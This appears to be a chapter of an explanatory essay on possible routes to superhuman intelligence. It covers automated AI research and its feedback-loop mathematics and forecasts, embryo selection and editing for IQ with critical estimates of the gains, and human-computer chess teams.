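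## Automated AI research: software, chips and factories

Progress might become a hundred times faster if AI did the research that produces better AI. Good imagined one machine designing a better one. In the current form of his argument, a company runs many thousands of copies of a model as researchers. The copies write code, run experiments and train the next model, much as the company's human staff do now. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, splits the process into three feedback loops.

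### Three loops and three explosions

In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other methods that get more ability out of the same chips. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although developers can add some improvements to a finished model much sooner.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits. The same factories then make better chips. A new design can go into production within weeks, but the new chips matter only once many have been made. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so making as many chips as already exist takes roughly a year.

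The chip production loop needs robots that can do all the physical work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. More factories make more chips, which run more and better AI, and that AI designs better robots. A new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate the loops in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their staff do it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on know-how that specialists pass on in person, and robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI. The loops can also combine, which gives three possible explosions. For example, a software loop that has stalled may start again when better chips arrive.

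| Intelligence explosion | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress would accelerate | Room for growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Training a model (months) | About 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Making a new stock of chips (many months) | About 75% | 10^18-fold |
| Full stack | Building factories (years) | About 90% | 10^23-fold |

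The chances are rough judgements that leave out regulation and war. They rise down the table because there is better evidence of strong feedback for hardware than for software. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced around five doublings of computing power per dollar. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, so growth accelerates if the robots improve at all, unless raw materials become scarce.

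The last column is an estimate of how far each explosion could go before it reached physical limits. For software, Davidson and colleagues assumed that the first AI as good as top human experts would take 10^29 operations to train. A person learns with about 10^24, so training could become 10^5 times more efficient before it matched the brain. They guessed that software could improve by a further factor of 10^7 beyond the brain, though nobody has much evidence about that part. Together, the two factors make 10^12. Effective computing power had been growing about tenfold a year, so software alone could supply about twelve years of progress at that pace.

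The three explosions also bear on the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson, because each man could be right about a different one. A software explosion could stay inside one company, since it needs only chips that the company already has. A full-stack explosion would involve mines, power stations and factories in many countries, which is much closer to Hanson's picture.

### When the software loop accelerates

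Let A be the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and R the research effort. A standard equation from growth economics is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) · R^m

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(−b) · R^m. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Bostrom called recalcitrance. The exponent m measures how much progress speeds up as research effort increases. If m is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress 62% faster instead of 100%, because some researchers duplicate one another's work.

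While people do the research, software can grow at a steady rate only if R^m keeps up with A^b. A is then proportional to R^(m/b), so each doubling of research effort brings m/b doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to research. (When effort grows exponentially, the cumulative total doubles as often as the yearly figure, so it makes no difference which one is used.)

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. In suitable units R = A, and the equation becomes

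dA/dt = A^(1−b+m)

The growth rate, A^(m−b), rises as software improves if m > b, or equivalently if r > 1.

If m = 0.7 and b = 0.5, then r = 1.4 and the growth rate is A^0.2. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take about 7.7 times as long as the first (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + … ≈ 7.7). If m is 0.35 instead, r is 0.7 and the growth rate is A^(−0.15). Each doubling then takes 1.11 times as long as the one before, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

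| m (with b = 0.5) | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.87 | 5.8 first doublings | 7.7 first doublings |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.11 | 17 | 575 |

If the first doubling takes a month, the trillionfold gain that would use up all the estimated room for improvement takes under eight months when r is 1.4 and about 48 years when it is 0.7. The times for a thousandfold gain are much closer, at six months when r is 1.4 and seventeen when it is 0.7. A thousandfold gain is about three years of progress at the recent pace, so a large burst is possible even when r is below 1, if automation speeds up research enough at the start. A first doubling of one month already assumes a big jump in speed, because software efficiency that triples every year doubles only about every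 seven and a half months.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore modelled the initial jump as well as r, the duplication of work and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

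### Estimates of r

Epoch AI estimated r in several fields of software by comparing growth in research effort with growth in efficiency. The estimates ranged from 0.8, for the chess program Stockfish, to 3.5, for programs that solve logic puzzles. Davidson and Houlden adjusted figures like these for the conditions of a software explosion and for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Their central estimate was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

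With b = 0.5, an r of 1.2 gives dA/dt = A^1.1, the gentlest hyperbolic curve in the first section, which reaches infinity in about fifteen times the first doubling time. But the range for r includes values at which progress slows down and values at which it runs away in a few steps, so the even odds in Forethought's table fairly reflect current knowledge. The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. Improvements must get harder to find as software approaches its limits, and r must eventually fall below 1.

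Better data would only partly narrow the range. AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to past improvement. In a software explosion, the number of researchers would rise sharply while the number of chips stayed the same.

### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, and experiments take chips. If brilliant researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, the equation above is wrong, because R cannot grow in proportion to A. Economists describe this with a formula in which the speed of research depends on two inputs that may or may not replace each other:

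speed = (½·C^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is computing power for experiments and L is the work of researchers. Both start at 1. With C fixed, adding researchers can increase the speed without limit if ρ is zero or positive, but there is a ceiling if ρ is negative. That ceiling is twice the initial speed if ρ is −1, four times if it is −0.5, and 32 times if it is −0.2.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, is the best-known attempt to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. It used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of the analysis found that they could replace each other easily and without limit, while the other found that they could hardly do so at all. The second version measured a company's computing power relative to the size of the leading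 models, which amounts to assuming that only experiments near full scale are informative. A decade of data from four companies is too little to show which version is right.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, reply that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. The same chips can therefore run more experiments and finish training sooner. If a method makes training ten times as efficient, a developer can repeat last year's 90-day run in nine days. This is a good answer to the worry about training time, and also to the bottleneck if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. It is weaker if each new idea has to be tested on a model that uses all of the company's chips.

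A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a little evidence from researchers' own preferences. It asked them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff, which suggests that they find computing power harder to spare than staff.

### How long a task AI can do

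The evidence on how much research AI can already do grew greatly in 2026. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures, mostly on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added the harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure given earlier and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had reported a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. If the faster rate continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in the autumn of 2028.

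The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human task times included, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

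METR's usual tasks are also tidier than research, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tried some tasks that call for judgement for the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff thought none of them were useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A research leader relies heavily on this kind of judgement to decide which experiments to run on the available chips.

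OpenAI measured its agents on the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from such data that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He is right about the level of ability, since an agent that succeeds slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon roughly a tenth of METR's figure. Some of this gap arises because the people in METR's trials had no background in each task and so took longer than an insider would.

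Naam also thought the horizon inside OpenAI was growing much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, judging by the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. But on a curve like METR's, the rates for March and October imply faster growth, with the task length for a given success rate doubling every two and a half to five months. If so, real research lags METR's tasks by about a year, which would delay automation but not prevent it.

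### How much faster research has become

Benjamin Todd, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on the share of its research that AI does. On that trend, the company's model, Claude, would lead its research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it fully by the end of that year. The projection assumes that the trend holds, although the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

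METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much faster research was going, which the share of research led by AI does not show. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of it.

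The estimate is less solid than the interval suggests. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can raise the pace without any feedback loop. However, METR's comparison period already included the early reasoning models, so the introduction of reasoning models can't easily explain a further doubling.

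Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times as more data came in.

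Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such reports deserve suspicion, because experienced programmers in a METR trial in early 2025 thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI speeds programmers up, but the trial had become unreliable by then.

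The estimate of r depends on the size of the exaggeration. Suppose that software supplies half of AI progress and that the other half, from extra computing power, kept its old pace. Software progress must then have sped up about 2.8 times for overall progress to run 1.9 times as fast. If staff really had become 12 times as productive, m would be only about 0.41 and, with b = 0.5, r would be 0.8. If the true gain was fourfold, m would be about 0.74 and r about 1.5. The more useful the assistants really are, the worse the prospects for a runaway, because a larger increase in effort would have produced the same speedup.

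According to McCandlish's summary of METR's conclusions, AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model. The Indian Express reported that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

AI has gone much further in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

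### Forecasts and their revisions

Tom Davidson's first full model of the process, from 2023, covered software, chip research, rising spending and the effects of partial automation. Davidson and Houlden later left out the last three to study the software loop more closely. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of all cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. His median was about three years, with full automation in the early 2040s. With corrected inputs, the same model gives a date of about 2030, according to the 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Even very aggressive inputs produce a takeoff of months, so Davidson and his Forethought co-authors now think Bostrom's fast takeoff, which would take minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely.

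*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario month by month. In it, a leading American company has an AI that beats its best programmers by March 2027, one that beats its best researchers by about August, and superintelligence by the end of the year. The accompanying forecast put AI research at 5 times its unaided human pace in March, 25 times in August and 2,000 times in December. This acceleration is much steeper than any in Davidson's central case, mainly because Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected better researchers to get far more out of the same chips.

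Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since changed their dates twice. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 when the scenario appeared. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, which he leads, released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. The date moved because the new model included a smaller boost from partly automated research. METR's findings at Anthropic then led them to move the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2026 that the intelligence explosion would happen "in 2027 after all", as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported.

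Thezvi noted that a twofold speed-up in October 2026 was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam estimates that task lengths inside OpenAI are far behind it. Both can be true if people get a lot of help from agents that still can't work alone for long, which is roughly how Anthropic's staff described their work to METR. A forecast that moves three years later and back again within twelve months is very sensitive to small changes in the data.

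Other forecasters interpret the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch's estimates of r, expects full automation to take much longer, partly because he doubts that more research talent can make up for a shortage of computing power.

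## Raising human intelligence by genetics

Good's loop could also work through people, since more intelligent people do better science and some of them could study how to make the next generation more intelligent still. This biological route is one of the four Vinge listed. Unlike ordinary reproduction, choosing embryos by their genes might be an extendible method in Chalmers's sense, because the results should improve as geneticists learn more.

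The loop is slow because each generation has to grow up before it can do research. A baby born in 2027 would begin a research career around 2050. In that time, an AI developer that needs three months to train a model could go through about ninety generations of models.

### The best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom worked out what parents would gain if they could test for intelligence too.

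The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. One couple's embryos differ less than strangers do, and Shulman and Bostrom put the standard deviation of their genetic potential at 7.5 points. That figure follows if genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ (the square of the standard deviation) and half of that genetic variance lies between siblings:

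15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos, the best of ten should therefore beat a random one by 7.5 × 1.54 = 11.5 points, which the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one. The best of a thousand is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or 24 points, so a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain.

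This calculation assumes that the laboratory can read an embryo's genetic potential perfectly. In practice it computes a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of a very large number of genetic variants, nearly all of them tiny. If the score accounts for a share s of the variance in IQ, the expected gain is

15 × √(s/2) × (expected best of n, in standard deviations)

and s = 0.5 gives Shulman and Bostrom's result. Researchers have to estimate s by comparing brothers and sisters. Across unrelated people, a score also reflects ancestry and the home that the parents provide, which are the same for all of a couple's embryos.

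### What an imperfect score can do

As Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains, Karavani and colleagues estimated the gain in *Cell* in 2019 by simulating embryos from the genomes of real people. They assumed five embryos per couple, the typical number for one IVF cycle. Choosing the embryo with the highest score raised IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Choosing for height added about 2.5 centimetres, a larger gain relative to the normal spread. But in a sample of real families averaging ten children, the child with the best height score grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of them.

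Better polygenic scores would increase the gain from embryo selection, up to a limit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* bases its limit on a large 2022 study of siblings, which implies that even an ideal score of the usual kind would explain 14% of the variance in IQ. Selecting the best of ten embryos would then add about 6 points. According to the essay, a person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average, so parents would be unlikely to notice the gain in their own child, although an average gain of 6 points across a population would still matter. Gwern's earlier *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the limit at 9 points, using genetic estimates that did not come from comparing siblings.

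| Share of variance explained | Basis | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | Score available in 2022 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 14% | Limit from the 2022 sibling study | 4.6 | 6.1 | 13 |
| 19% | Company's claim, 2026 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15 |
| 33% | Gwern's limit | 7.1 | 9.4 | 20 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24 |

Most couples would gain less than the table shows. Older women produce fewer viable embryos, and some embryos that look healthy never lead to a birth. Parents who also select for height or against disease have to accept a lower score for intelligence. The scores are considerably less accurate for people without European ancestry. Carmi Lab adds that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with anorexia and autism, so parents might unknowingly select for a higher risk of both.

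### What companies sell

Companies in the United States already sell embryo screening for intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. Nucleus Genomics, whose investors include Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, has advertised a similar service in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby". In September 2026 its founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points".

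The company's own white paper supports a gain of about half that size. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skip the test would get the worst one only by bad luck. Compared with an average embryo, choosing the best of ten adds about 7 points, and choosing the best of five adds about 5.

These smaller figures follow from the white paper's claim that the score explains 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. That is above the 14% limit because Nucleus adjusted its figure upwards to allow for the imprecision of the test behind it. The same adjustment raises the limit to about 23% if about 60% of the variance in such test results reflects lasting differences in ability, which is plausible for a short test. The adjustment is reasonable because genes affect a person's ability and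 not the errors in a test. But the 19% is the company's own estimate, and it comes from siblings of European ancestry. Nucleus also says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance. If so, a score that captured all of it would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos to only about 9 points.

A week before the launch, the advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if choosing embryos by score does raise IQ on average. By Nucleus's figures, choosing among five embryos raises IQ by 0.36 standard deviations. The 2019 height score gave a slightly larger gain in height, about 0.4 standard deviations, yet the top-scoring child was the tallest in only a quarter of large families. The top-scoring embryo of ten is probably not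 the smartest, although it has a better chance than one picked at random.

Professional bodies oppose the practice. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics did not recommend polygenic screening of embryos for clinical use, even against disease. In December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) also said that clinics should not offer it yet. Its ethics committee's opinion, *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), also rules out selection for nonmedical traits. These are recommendations, and screening is legal in the United States. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes federal oversight as fragmented and calls for Congress to intervene.

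One round of embryo selection would not transform science. If every child gained 7 points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145, but if only 1% of parents used selection, the number would rise by about 3%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise thought embryo selection on its own would have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

### Several generations in a laboratory

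Shulman and Bostrom expected much more from combining selection with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. Technicians would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn these into eggs and sperm, and combine them to make a new batch. They would repeat this to accumulate gains before a doctor transferred an embryo to a womb. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for the eggs and sperm to mature. At that pace, five generations of selection would take about two and a half years instead of more than a century.

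If both parents of each batch are the best of ten, every round raises the average by 11.5 points as long as the spread stays at 7.5. Five rounds would add 58 points, or 36 with a score that explains 19% of the variance. The real gains would be smaller in both cases, because selection reduces the variation it depends on. Scores also become less accurate over the generations, as the shuffling of DNA separates the markers geneticists measure from the variants that affect the brain.

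Repeatedly crossing embryos from one couple would cause severe inbreeding, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use much of its selection to remove harmful genes. With many donors, the child would be less closely related to the parents who raised it, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might put people off. The main technical obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Nucleus, by contrast, only ranks embryos from an ordinary IVF cycle.

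Nobody can measure an embryo's intelligence, so even with faster breeding, researchers would learn whether it had worked only as the children grew up. A cautious programme would wait for those results before adding more rounds, which would bring the cycle back to about twenty years. Going ahead sooner would mean relying on a score that nobody had checked in people with such unusual combinations of genes.

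Some of a parent's genetic variants can affect a child without being inherited, by influencing the home or the parent's behaviour. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* discusses an analysis of the UK Biobank, a large British health database, that found a correlation of −0.59 between variants' direct effects on the IQ of the people who carry them and these indirect effects on their children. This is puzzling, because one would expect variants that raise a parent's IQ to help the child indirectly too. When the analysts simulated two unrelated effects in an unrepresentative sample of volunteers, they got only −0.26. If the pattern is real, a programme of several rounds could lose some of its gains in later generations. According to the essay, it is more likely that geneticists do not yet understand something about these scores, which would also be a concern.

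### Editing embryos

Selection can only choose among gene combinations produced by chance, whereas editing changes DNA at chosen places. Gwern (2016), in *Embryo editing for intelligence*, saw an advantage in that editing could work on a single embryo, without a batch to compare. He has since abandoned these notes as obsolete and recommends a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues on editing many genes at once. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by advocates, gives a technical roadmap for large-scale heritable editing of traits from diabetes risk to intelligence.

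The number of edits needed is a serious difficulty. Suppose that 10,000 variants, all equally common and equally powerful, account for half of the variance in IQ. Replacing one copy of one variant would then change IQ by 0.15 points, and a gain of 15 points would take 100 replacements. Real variants differ in their effects, and editors would start with the largest, but they would have to know which variants cause the differences in IQ. A polygenic score does not require this knowledge, because a marker that has no effect itself but sits next to the causal variant predicts almost as well, whereas editing that marker would not change IQ.

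Every edit also carries some risk of damaging DNA elsewhere, and the child would pass any damage on. Using eggs and sperm grown from stem cells would reduce this risk, because technicians could edit cells in a dish, check them, and use only the good ones. Many countries prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos. Companies that sell embryo selection do not expect editing to compete with it soon. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

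### Beyond the human range

A single round of selection gives a couple a child they might have had anyway, so it cannot raise intelligence beyond the present human range, though repeated selection might. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports his conclusion that genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

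Nine rounds at 11.5 points each would add about 104 IQ points. A gain of this size is more plausible than it may seem, because it only slightly exceeds the natural range. Roughly 100 billion people have been born, and on a bell curve the most intelligent of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations, or 100 points, above average. The genetic variation needed for such a gain exists, because even very intelligent people carry only some of the favourable variants.

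The arithmetic assumes that the effects of genes keep adding up far outside the range where they have been measured. Animal breeding offers some support, since breeders have pushed traits such as the growth of chickens well past the original limits, but this has often harmed the animals' health. An IQ of 200 also has no clear meaning, because IQ ranks people against one another and there is nobody to compare with at that level. The result might be a population comparable to the best scientists in history, or one that does well on tests but is less healthy. Even the better outcome would be close to the border of Vinge's strong superhumanity, since these would still be human brains running at human speed.

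### People first, then AI

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted to build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he now sees more intelligent humans as a main way out of the danger from such an AI, provided somebody can delay it. He hopes these humans could solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that are safe for people.

The essay, whose author works on raising human intelligence, adds several arguments. Making everyone less intelligent would presumably not make the world safer, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. Good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones, just as running a reactor takes more knowledge than making one melt down. A world with millions of geniuses working on cancer and ageing would have less reason to gamble on AI. Very intelligent AI researchers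 might also recognise the danger of their own work and stop.

An obvious objection is that many of these people would go to work for AI companies and bring the danger closer. tsvibt accepts that this is possible, but replies that a society which turns talent into danger has a deeper problem, which also takes intelligence to fix. That reply does not settle whether the help would come before the harm, because enhanced researchers would enter the world as it is, where AI companies can pay them very well. The argument from coincidence is weak for the same reason, since the danger depends on what people work on and in what order, as well as on how clever they are.

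Ethical objections apply whatever happens with AI. Carmi Lab mentions the forced sterilisations and mass murder that eugenics led to in the twentieth century, as well as unequal opportunities and stigma. Letting parents choose is very different from having a state choose for them, but it doesn't prevent inequality, especially if the gains accumulate in families that can pay. tsvibt's case depends on making the technology widely available, so that a small enhanced group cannot escape everyone else's control. The children would bear most of the risk and cannot consent to it.

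Timing is the hardest objection to answer. If AI can automate its own research by 2028 or soon after, as some of the forecasters in the previous section expect, a baby born in 2027 will still be a toddler. Better AI could speed up the genetics, but children would not grow up any faster. The plan therefore needs a pause in AI development of at least 25 years, plus the time needed to make stem-cell eggs and sperm safe. Advocates can fairly answer that AI progress may stall or governments may stop it, and an early start would then be worthwhile. That is a good reason to fund some research now, but the plan still depends on a pause that today's unenhanced humans would have to arrange.

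## Human-computer teams, brain implants and networks

Intelligence amplification does not have to wait for children to grow up, because adults can use a better tool as soon as somebody makes it. Vinge expected it to be easier than building an AI because engineers could start with people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems, and add abilities they lack, such as fast calculation and exact memory. In 1993 he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

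This is a good argument that a human-computer team starts ahead of a computer alone. But the team may lose that lead, because the computer improves every year and the person doesn't.

Vinge listed projects that computer scientists could begin at once. They included programs that let people use intuition to steer a computer's search for the best solution, tools that combine an artist's taste with a machine's graphics, and access to networks away from a desk. He also wanted decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user, and software that would let a group work as a "combination organism". He thought people vastly underestimated the internet. Several of the tools he proposed are now ordinary products, but it is hard to say how much more intelligent they make anyone. His proposal to let human-computer teams enter chess tournaments is much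 easier to judge because chess has winners and ratings.

### The chess test

Garry Kasparov tried teaming up with a computer in June 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each consulting a chess program, and drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Six games are too few to prove much, but the programs seem to have cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

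In 2005 the Playchess website held the first of eight "freestyle" tournaments, which allowed any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial programs. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a strong colleague. Some of their opponents were rated about 1,000 points higher, a gap at which the weaker player normally scores 0.3% of the points. The supercomputer Hydra also entered, in versions running on 16 and 32 processors, and ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that both went out early.

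Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes an essay in which Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process could beat both a strong computer and a strong player with a worse process. The amateurs were skilled at making their computers examine the right positions deeply. The computers did amplify the players' abilities, but in an unexpected way, because knowing how to use the programs mattered more than knowing chess.

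Human-computer teams already had only a small advantage over computers playing alone in freestyle chess. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) used a later, stronger program to grade the moves in all eight freestyle events and in computer-only games from the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best performances when ranked by how often a player chose the program's preferred move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when judged by the size of their errors. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in a freestyle qualifying event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007), although a human entrant won the final. In a large freestyle tournament ten years later, a program came first and the best human-computer team came third.

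When DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in December 2017, Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is *Over* Skynet Goes Live* (2017) declared that the human now added "absolutely nothing" to human-computer teams. AlphaZero had beaten another program, not a team, so its victory didn't show this directly. Correspondence chess gives better evidence, because players have days for each move and may use any program. Jon Edwards describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a prepared move that people and programs had both overlooked because it seems at first to lose a piece. He won the world championship that ended in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. A tally on Chess.com, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, counts 119 draws in the final's 136 games. One player lost 13 of the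 17 decisive games, and the other players drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other.

So many draws also make the test less sensitive. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a team that already plays almost perfectly could not improve its results through any remaining human insight. Edwards still saw some hope in slow manoeuvres too long for the programs to foresee.

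People have also lost the job of choosing between chess programs that disagree. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that this was most of what the human partner did, and describes a system in which another program makes the choice.

### Choosing whom to trust

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) simulated such teams to study how a team can work out which member to trust, and whether this requires chess expertise. One member was Maia, a program trained to play like a good human amateur, and the other was Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their two moves. Against a fixed opponent, Maia alone scored 40% and a version of Leela of similar strength scored 35%. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored 48%, and giving that program much more time to calculate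 raised this only to 50%. With a manager that had learned from the results of the team's own games which member to trust in which kind of position, the team scored 54%, even though this manager never saw the two suggested moves.

As Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions, the gain from pairing it with a weaker player shrank and then vanished. A manager that could simulate the opponent's replies in advance still achieved a large gain. The weaker player therefore still suggested some better moves, but no manager without that advance knowledge could identify them.

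This problem is not peculiar to chess. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, defines two measures of a team's success, where P is performance, H the human and A the AI:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

In augmentation the AI helps the person, while in synergy the person also helps the AI. Vinge's route needs synergy, because otherwise the AI alone would be the more intelligent of the two.

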